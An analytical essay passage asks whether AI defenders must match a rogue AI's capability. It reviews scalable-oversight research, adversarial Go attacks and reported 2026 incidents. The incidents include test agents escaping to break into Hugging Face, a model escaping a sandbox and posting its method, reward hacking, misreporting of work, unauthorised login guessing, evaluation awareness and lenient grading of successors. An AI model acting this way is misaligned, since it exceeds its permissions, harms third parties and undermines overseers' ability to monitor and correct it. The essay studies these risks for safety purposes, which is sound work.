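The tested models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap assume that the trends stay linear beyond the observed range. Guards will do better than the table suggests if attackers' performance levels off first, and worse if their own does.

The models were also role-playing. In Wargames, an AI wins by proposing plans that convince the narrator, but it might be unable to carry them out. The experiments took place in early 2025, with models much weaker than today's, and the researchers told the models to deceive.

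Later work suggests that this kind of deception is unusually easy to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested lie detectors on two Llama models. The detectors were almost perfect when the models were told to lie, but did little better than chance when the models lied without instructions. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that lie detectors worked better on more capable models, but most of them did much worse on models trained to deceive than on models merely told to. A real rogue AI would probably be more like the models trained to deceive, so experiments with models told to lie may overstate how well defending AIs would detect a rogue's lies.

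### Does the weaker overseer add anything?

An overseer is useful only if relying on its judgement works better than trusting the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The participants could question an older GPT model, which they knew was usually right. Their final answers were right 71% of the time and the model's own answers 75% of the time, so they would have done better to always accept the model's answers.

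Some participants first saw the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped them when the model was wrong but didn't make them more accurate overall. In another experiment, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. These results don't justify trusting an AI that may be rogue. If it deceives people only on the questions that matter most to it, someone who always trusts it will be right most of the time and still lose control.

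*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to make the overseer's job easier. Two strong AI advisers that disagreed had to find the exact point in dispute, and could change their answers. A weaker judge then got 62.1% of questions right, compared with 49.2% after a debate in which the advisers couldn't change sides. But the better adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time without any discussion. When the advisers reached agreement, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases.

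The advisers did almost all the work, which is fine if they are honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers generally are, and accept that a fundamentally dishonest one would defeat either method. Two misaligned advisers could agree on a lie, and this judge would probably accept it.

### Help from a stronger critic

Debate is more promising when one strong AI looks for another's mistakes and a weaker judge checks the first one's objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, including Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding a critic made the judge more accurate than when it was given only the case for the answer. The judges' rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single written critique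 provided nearly all the benefit.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. This supports a modified form of the parity premise. The judge could be weaker than the AI it oversaw, but it needed help from a critic about as strong as that AI. The company would still have to find such a critic, but it might not have to trust it completely, because the judge could check each objection.

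People may be better judges than weaker AIs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known science and technology. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, but they didn't improve when they heard a single AI argue one side. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may have been chance.

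Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. With a weighted vote, the human judges' combined accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Panels of three to seven AI judges didn't improve significantly, however they reached a decision. In panels of identical AIs, a minority switched answers more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The reverse was true in panels of different models, so a company that wants its security AIs to discuss a case should probably use a mix of models, as the problem of correlated errors also suggests.

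### When the stronger AI can practise

In these experiments, the stronger AI had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave it that chance in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker Gemini model accepted its answer. The stronger model soon learned to get wrong answers accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

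The researchers then had one copy of the same model answer and another try to convince the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and held up as training continued. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, it was easier to fool, but an extra round of argument largely made up for this.

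This is some of the best evidence that a weaker overseer can stay useful while a stronger AI learns to exploit it. But the method worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic learned to win nearly every time, whether or not the answer was wrong. Mathematics also has definite answers, and it may be much harder to judge whether an agent's explanation of a strange file transfer is honest.

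Researchers still don't know whether a judge fails because the other AI is so much stronger or because the judge itself is weak. If only the judge's own capability matters, a security AI that is good enough today will not become steadily less effective as rogue AIs improve. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tried to separate the two explanations using small models, but it had little evidence about judges weaker than the AI they were judging. There is also no track record to consult, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

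### A weak program that beats a superhuman one

In the board game Go, a weaker program has reliably beaten a stronger one. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, was far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy. Their program lost to human amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

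The program won by leading KataGo into a kind of blunder that people easily avoid. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost. More thinking time helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions before each move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the program's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

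Elo ratings can't describe this result. A program that wins 97% of its games against KataGo should be rated about 600 points above it, and KataGo is far above any amateur. The formula therefore predicts that the program would almost always beat amateurs, but they beat it. A single number works only when players who beat strong opponents also beat weak ones, so a rating gap is not a guarantee for either side.

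KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack. The original program then almost never won, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, and newly trained attackers got past them all:

| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
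|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on known attacks | 92% of games |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 90% of games |
| A different type of neural network | 78% of games |

Protecting KataGo against any one known attack took few resources, and the defences made new attacks take more computing power to find. After the nine rounds, a different attacker won 81% of games, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions per move. However, the attacker that had won 90% of games still won 42% when the defender searched far more positions than that. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, and that full protection might require training against a much larger variety of attacks.

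The Go result at first seems encouraging for the use of weaker defenders. The winning program is roughly the kind of narrow AI LeCun imagined, one that could defeat a more capable AI because it did nothing else. The company trained the copying agent, so it probably has a copy of the agent's model. A small security AI could practise against that copy thousands of times on an isolated network, until it found a reliable way to make the agent reveal itself.

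But the rogue can do the same to the defenders. KataGo lost to a weaker player, so a security AI at level 120 might have a blind spot that a rogue at level 80 could exploit. Matching the rogue's capability may therefore be unnecessary in some contests and insufficient in others. The weaker side won at Go because it could practise against a fixed copy of its opponent. If anyone can download the company's security AI, the rogue can practise against it too. The company's copy of the rogue, meanwhile, becomes less useful each time the rogue changes how it works.

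## What do recent cyberattacks and runaway agents show about defenders?

In July 2026, AI agents got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Unlike the guards in Engels and colleagues' games, the defenders could call another company or switch a machine off. They could also ignore an alarm, as they did at one point.

OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it didn't intend to release. To see everything the models could do, it had switched off the safeguards that usually limit such work, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test problems, and went looking for them. Between 11 and 13 July they gained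 administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

These AIs were rogue in the sense that nobody at OpenAI intended or controlled the break-in. But OpenAI thinks the agents were only trying to solve the test, which makes them a fairly mild example. An AI trying to escape permanently would have had more reason to avoid detection.

### Warnings before the break-in

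OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the people on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service that supplied them with software, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were reaching the internet through a different flaw in the same software.

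In June, OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by ending the test, which requires no AI. The earlier ten-step calculation gave the defender a 65% chance of catching the rogue, assuming somebody acted on every alert. If staff act on only one alert in four, the chance drops to about 22%. Acting on every alert would then raise the chance as much as switching to a monitor that noticed four times as many steps.

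The July incident fits the parity premise better. OpenAI dealt with the flaws it knew about, and the agents found another in about a day. A defender who works that way has to be about as good at finding flaws as the AI it faces. OpenAI could also have disconnected the test machines from every service with outside access. That would have made the tests harder to run, but it wouldn't have required finding the next flaw before the agents did.

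The agents also left notes for each other, so a password that one of them found was soon available to the rest. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of these notes at the time. Agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems too, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

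### Who noticed first?

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July. It had concluded that a system of autonomous AI agents was responsible but didn't know which model they ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* records that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI found suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and keys that the agents had found, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

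OpenAI was slower to react than Hugging Face, even though it had the stronger AI, the records of the test and the power to end it. This suggests that the capability of each side's models doesn't decide such contests. Hugging Face's AI detection tools flagged the attack, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. These tools were presumably much less capable than the research model, but the agents were easy to notice because they took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face still didn't catch them in time to prevent the damage. In Willison's timeline, the agents gained administrator control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

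Hugging Face knew that its attacker was an AI, whereas officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise first had to find that out. Hugging Face still didn't know who could shut the agents down. It could cancel the stolen passwords, but only OpenAI could stop the agents, and OpenAI didn't yet know that they were its own.

OpenAI argues that the monitoring on its released products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it wasn't using that monitoring on these tests. The claim may well be right, although it is easier to show that a monitor would catch an attack once the attack is known.

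### When the defender's AI refuses to help

After the break-in, Hugging Face wanted an AI to help it read the logs, but the safeguards on the commercial models it tried blocked the work. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 instead, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

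The refusals are understandable because an attack log is full of the attacker's commands, and a model given the log can't easily distinguish a victim asking for help from another attacker.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" (Fortune, 2026). The story comes from Hugging Face itself, which earns money from open models and so had a reason to publicise it. But its experience was probably not unusual. Three weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into frequent refusals.

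A defender is limited to the most capable model that will help it. If a frontier model refuses to read the attack logs and a less capable open model will, the company has to defend itself with the open model. Refusals did not limit the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had switched off their safeguards.

AI companies try to get around this problem by checking who the defenders are. In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, and expanded Daybreak, its programme for giving defenders its security models and tools. Axios noted that days earlier OpenAI had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. So defenders can get a capable AI before the public does, but a company that first applies during an attack will probably get access too late.

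Governments can also cut off defenders' access to AI models. Fortune reported that in June US officials used export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on hacking.

### Three break-ins in 141,006 tests

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found three in which the model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models were doing hacking exercises in an environment belonging to Irregular, the company Lahav runs. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

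By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. In its alignment assessment of the incidents, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide anything. It also agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online after testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given it internet access.

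Anthropic found the first three cases by reviewing its records, too late to stop them. Catching them during the tests would have been difficult, because they were only three of 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand would have raised about 141 false alarms and at most three real ones, and somebody would have had to investigate them all. A security AI could understand every trick the rogue AI knows and still fail if its owners stopped reading its alerts because so many were false.

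Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of the summer's cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Cancelling those passwords would have closed that route to any agent, although a capable one might have found another.

### What ordinary security still stops

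Criminals were soon using AI agents too. On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The NCSC had not seen them exploit any new kinds of weakness, and it thinks good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

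This is good evidence against the parity premise for the attackers of 2026. Good practice mostly means installing updates promptly, taking unnecessary machines off the internet and using login methods that are hard to steal, none of which requires an AI. If a company has disconnected a forgotten server, an attacker at level 100 can't reach it over the internet any more easily than one at level 60. The capability an effective defender needs against such attacks, *d*, is far below the attacker's level.

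However, the NCSC could only count attacks that somebody had noticed. It says today's attack software is noisy and easy to detect, but warns that later versions may be stealthier. The attackers also had little reason to try anything difficult while so many organisations had left easy ways in. Their methods are therefore weak evidence of what a much more capable AI would do to a company that had closed off every easy way in. Good practice can prevent an attack, but organisations don't always follow it, as the rise in attacks shows.

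### A well-defended network with nobody on guard

A week later, AISI published results from a harder test it had designed in consultation with the NCSC. The test network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many of the recommended security practices, and its builders didn't deliberately add a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the research systems in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in, failed every time.

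All three models came out between July and November 2026, so a network that kept out one model fell to another within months, with no change to its defences. AISI had spent five months building the network, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The result supports the view that fixed defences stop attackers only up to a certain level of capability, unless someone has proved that those defences rule out whole classes of attack.

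*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no human or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The results therefore show how long good automatic protections last without active monitoring or response.

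GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A security team that noticed the intruder in the first hour would have had more than 14 hours to respond. But an attack of that length that began at 6 p.m. could be over by 9:30 the next morning, and the fastest run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they respond in time.

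An AI could monitor systems overnight, but an earlier test suggests this is difficult. In April 2026 the security company Simbian asked models to find evidence of attacks in computer records, and Security Today (2026) reported that none earned a passing score. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence for each category of attacker activity. Cheaper models such as GPT-5 found about 2%.

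A detection rate of 46% may be more useful than it sounds. If an attack leaves five independent traces, an AI that spots each one 46% of the time misses all five in only about 5% of cases, while an AI that spots each one 2% of the time misses all five in about 90%. Capability therefore matters a lot on this task, which supports the parity premise for defenders that have to recognise an attack under way. Simbian sells AI security products and tested models that others have since overtaken, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between them.

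Simbian also concluded that defending is harder for AIs than attacking, because an attacker knows when it has gained control of a machine, but a defender doesn't know how many traces of the attack it still has to find. David Chismon of the NCSC also thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Mistakes are also worse for defenders. If a criminal's agent crashes a server, the criminal may lose a few hours, but a company whose own security AI crashes the server has caused the kind of damage it was trying to prevent.

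### How long a lead do defenders have?

Criminals who use open-weight models have to wait until someone releases one that is good enough. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

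AISI found that open-weight models trailed by six to ten months in hacking in 2025, and it now puts the lag at four to six months. The NCSC expects open models to match the Zero Energy results in 2027. AISI warned in its earlier work that a narrow gap on past tasks doesn't show that open models will match the latest jumps in hacking ability as quickly.

Open models can also be much cheaper. The Decoder reports that a long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both prices are for the same amount of text, so they don't show what each successful attack would cost. Still, an attacker with $85 could run DeepSeek about 70 times.

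The lag gives defenders with frontier models time to prepare. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, a defender's four-month lead over the attacker counts as a lag of about −120 days. A company that needs 90 days to find and repair its flaws would finish 30 days before the attacker had an equally capable model. But a hospital that needs a year to replace its old software would be exposed for 245 days after that.

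Some criminals don't have to wait, because they buy access to commercial models from the illegal resellers the NCSC described. They still have to get past the models' safeguards, which also hindered Hugging Face.

A rogue AI from a leading laboratory has no such lag. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face read its logs with an open-weight model, and even the best vetting scheme couldn't have given it access to the attacking model, because OpenAI hadn't released that model to anyone.

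## If defenders must match the rogue, are they as hard to align as any frontier AI?

Suppose nothing can make up for the copying agent's greater skill, so the company needs a security AI at level 100. Whether it can build one it can trust depends on the difficulty premise, the claim that aligning a defender is as hard as aligning any other AI of the same capability. If the premise is true, the company should expect to fail to align the security AI, since it has already failed to align the agent.

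### Why alignment may get harder as AIs improve

Developers train AIs partly by rewarding work that people or other AIs judge to be good, so the training is only as reliable as the judging. A programmer can read a ten-line fix from a weak AI and tell whether it is safe. But in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had made a change throughout a 50-million-line program in a day. The payments company Stripe, which tested the model, said the job would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Nobody can carefully review that much work in a day. If reviewers only run tests, the training rewards any change that passes them, even if it has a flaw the tests don't cover.

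Deception also becomes harder to detect, because a more capable AI knows more about what its monitors look for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, ranks it among the most capable models tested at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and at completing a side task unnoticed. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. But these tests measure only whether a model can hide something, not whether it is inclined to.

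Tests become less informative if the AI recognises them. Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they took a situation to be a test and let that affect a real choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found such signs in 43% of test records for Mythos 5.2, its newest model, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that the figures don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result.

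A small experiment suggests that a model may cheat less when it is told that its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when its instructions mentioned that the task measured agents' behaviour. Adding this to Fable 5.1's instructions barely reduced its cheating, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the pattern holds, a company that tests its security AI in an obviously artificial setting could badly underestimate how often it will cheat in real use.

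Greater capability can also make alignment easier. A weak security AI might delete the company's backups because it mistakes them for copies of the rogue agent, while a stronger one would tell them apart. Better understanding prevents such mistakes, but it doesn't make an AI care about what its owners want. An AI that understands their wishes but has other goals can deceive them more easily.

### Are weaker AIs better aligned, or just less dangerous?

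Anthropic's tests of its 2026 models suggest that capability alone doesn't decide how well aligned an AI is. In these tests, an AI investigator puts each model through about 4,100 sessions, and another AI scores the model's behaviour. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than the less capable Opus 5, as you'd expect if more capable models were harder to align. But it did better than Sonnet 5, which is also less capable, and better than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had scored about the same as the less capable Opus 4.8.

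On narrower measures from the same system card, Mythos 5.1 misreported its work and cheated successfully less often than the older models listed here, but it was just as ready to guess a login:

| Behaviour | Earlier Claude models | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly misreporting its own work, in training | 0.59% for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18% |
| Cheating that earned a reward, in coding tasks during training | 0.12–0.44% | about 0.06% |
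| Trying to guess a login it hadn't been given, in a test | 100% | 100% |

Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards, measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone. The safeguards pass some risky requests to older, weaker models, which agreed to some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

These results don't show that capability makes alignment easier, because newer models also benefit from newer training methods, which may have improved faster than the problem got harder. The results also come from one company's tests of its own models, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people can trust a weaker AI because it has better intentions.

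A better reason to trust a weaker AI is that it can do less harm. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but also as probably its greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. If an older model does something reckless in one task in 10,000, costing $100 on average, the expected loss is one cent per task. If a newer model does so a tenth as often, but each incident costs $5,000 on average, the expected loss is five cents per task.

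One of the incidents behind this judgement involved an early version of Mythos Preview. Testers asked it to escape from a closed computer environment and notify a researcher, and it did both. It then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits that it didn't know how risky such early versions were when it first used them internally. In its automated tests, it had struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred.

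So "people can reliably align AIs only up to level 60" should mean that up to level 60 people can find out whether an AI does what they intend, and can correct it if it doesn't. Some AIs below that level could still be bad, and some above it could be good. Time helps too, since thousands of companies that have used a model for a year have had many chances to notice its faults. But they would learn little from this about a new model at level 100. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limit of its analysis that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", because that summer's hacking incidents had made the company less certain.

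### RAND's hunter/killer AI

A defender might be harder to align than an ordinary frontier AI, because its job requires dangerous abilities and the freedom to use them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND Corporation paper, Vermeer (2025) studied three last resorts against a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity: setting off nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AIs. He thought the specialised AIs were more likely to work than the other two options, but called them highly speculative.

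One of them is a hunter/killer AI, which would track the rogue across infected machines and delete it. It would need to break into computers and stay there, overcome an adaptable opponent, and remain under human control or be effectively aligned. Vermeer assumes the hacking ability would be available, since the rogue would already have it. But he thinks the AI may be unable to both defeat the rogue and stay under control, because a defender without the rogue's independence might lose.

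Speed is one reason. Suppose a person must approve every deletion and takes ten minutes each time, while each copy of the rogue makes another every minute. One copy will have become 1,024 by the time the person approves its deletion.

The rogue can also attack people's means of controlling the defenders. A hunter/killer AI that obeys orders to stop must be able to verify them, or the rogue could send a fake one. Engineers can make it accept only orders with a digital signature, which nobody can forge without a secret key, but the rogue may then steal the key or trick the people who hold it. Vermeer sees a similar problem with "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would use up the computing power the rogue needs. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but he treats it as optional, partly because the rogue might find and use it.

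Today's models have weaknesses that a rogue could exploit in this way. Mythos 5.1 was more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of permission that it couldn't verify. A hunter/killer AI with that habit might spare a copy of the rogue because it read in a file that management had approved the copy.

A hunter/killer AI would also have to read files that the rogue had written, which might contain instructions meant for it. A more capable defender may be better at resisting them. Anthropic describes a test in which a specially trained attacker hid instructions in material for coding tasks. The attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts against Sonnet 5, but in none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Fable's safeguards had sent about 64% of its requests to an older model, against which the attacks often succeeded. Still, the result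 is a reason to doubt that a more capable defender is worse in every respect.

In reply to his own worry, Vermeer suggests that more computing power might make up for the hunter/killer AI's restrictions, provided that capability in practice depends on computing power. The rogue would have to steal computing power from scattered devices, while the hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres. If the restrictions made it need ten times as much computing power for the same work, but it had a hundred times as much as the rogue, it would still be ahead.

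However, a data centre doesn't make a person approve deletions any faster. Some rogues may also start inside a large data centre, as the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests did. Vermeer's reply is a reason to think a restricted defender is more likely to win, but it doesn't make people more likely to succeed in restricting the defender, and if they fail, a second rogue has a data centre.

The conflict between winning and staying under control is probably a matter of degree. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI needs so much freedom because it works on everyone's computers, where many defenders would have no legal right to act. The company could let its security AI disconnect any of its own machines without asking but require approval to erase one, since a mistaken erasure could destroy records for good and a mistaken disconnection might only lose an hour's work. Limiting the AI to actions that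 people can reverse reduces the harm it could do if misaligned, without making it any less skilled. So the difficulty premise is stronger for defenders that chase a rogue across the world than for those that guard a small area.

### A defender with no goals

In their 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI", Yoshua Bengio and colleagues agree that a guardrail AI must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, since it could otherwise miss harm that the guarded AI had planned. But they deny that it must be as dangerous as an equally capable agent. A Scientist AI is meant to understand the world without having goals of its own, so it would have no reason to deceive people or resist shutdown.

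Its central part is a Predictor, which estimates how likely events are and what an action would probably cause. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how the Predictor could work with an agent, a separate program that can act. The agent proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the consequences before anyone carries it out. If the company blocked every action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, an agent that took 10,000 actions a day would have at most about a 1% daily chance of causing such harm, as long as the forecasts were right.

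Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor honest. First, the training data present a statement as evidence that somebody made it, not as a fact. If a company has declared its product safe, the Predictor learns that the company declared this and has to judge the product's safety separately. Likewise, it should treat a log entry that reads "no copies found" as something a program wrote, perhaps one the agent controls.

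The other feature is consequence-invariance, which means training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Without it, a Predictor could learn to make forecasts that cause themselves to come true. It might forecast that a server will be offline by noon, which would lead worried staff to switch it off. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes separate cases for the Predictor's accuracy and its safety, and gives a mathematical safety bound. The case for accuracy depends on assumptions about engineering and about what statements mean, so how well the bound holds in practice depends on the system people actually build.

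But a Predictor can't chase a rogue by itself. An agent has to propose the actions, and if that agent is misaligned, it may look for harmful plans that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe. Even if the Predictor wrongly passes only one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that can keep submitting new ones will probably get one through. The company can shut the agent down after its first few rejected plans, but a capable agent might submit only plans it expects to pass.

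People could also turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it which command is most likely to remove the rogue, carrying out that command, describing the result, and asking again. The whole system would then be pursuing a goal, even though the Predictor itself would still have none. The system's safety would depend on what people asked for, and on whether their questions ruled out answers that removed the rogue but caused terrible harm.

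Vermeer objects that guardrails might hold a hunter/killer AI back so much that it loses. Under the one-in-a-million rule, the company could never wipe a hospital's server that probably held a copy of the rogue, even if leaving the copy there was more dangerous than wiping the server. The Predictor could estimate both dangers, but people would still have to decide which to accept. *AI Safety* also doesn't treat the Predictor as sufficient by itself, and recommends independent checks and operational controls around it.

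The proposal is therefore more promising for preventing rogues than for fighting them. A company could have used such a guardrail to stop the copying agent's first unauthorised transfer. If somebody builds an accurate and honest frontier Predictor, the difficulty premise will be false for that kind of defender, but not necessarily for the agents it supervises.

### Can each generation help align the next?

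Developers might not have to align a level-100 defender alone. They could use an aligned level-60 AI to help train a level-70 one, and so on. This is similar to nested oversight, except that the weaker AI helps teach the stronger one as well as check it.

An early test of this idea was a 2023 study of weak-to-strong generalization by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained GPT-4, then a leading model, on answers from a much weaker model, which were often wrong. They wanted to know whether GPT-4 would copy the mistakes or work out what its teacher was trying to teach. They measured the result as

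share of the gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible student's score − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct answers would score 90%, a student that scores 84% after training on the teacher's answers has recovered 80% of the gap. With the best method tested, GPT-4 recovered nearly that much on a set of language tasks. It recovered far less when it had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to what alignment requires. The tests also didn't involve a model that was trying to mislead anyone.

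By 2026 AI companies were using older models to check newer ones. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 screen Mythos 5.1's work for cheating during training. Mythos 5 then acted as both investigator and judge in the behavioural tests, and another copy compared the draft alignment report with the staff's internal discussions. It found the draft accurate and unusually candid, but pointed out some omissions.

AIs can do this checking on a scale that people can't. After finding that Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one record a minute without a break would need more than 17 years to do the same. The search found the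 four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious.

But older models can miss what newer ones do. Before Mythos 5.1 was trained to operate a computer, Anthropic used less capable models to test the practice environments, and they missed some of the ways to cheat. During the training, staff noticed that some tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. About half of the environments turned out to encourage cheating or leave a way to do it, and Anthropic temporarily removed them from future training. It has since found that weaker models discover more of the same loopholes when given much more computing power and better instructions. This is encouraging for developers who want to use several weaker AIs to oversee a strong one, although the stronger models had already revealed which loopholes to look for.

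An AI that checks its successors may also grade them too leniently. Mythos 5.1 was the first Claude model since Opus 4.7 to grade work slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written it. Even a small bias could let a series of models drift a long way before anyone notices, if each model overlooks faults in the next.

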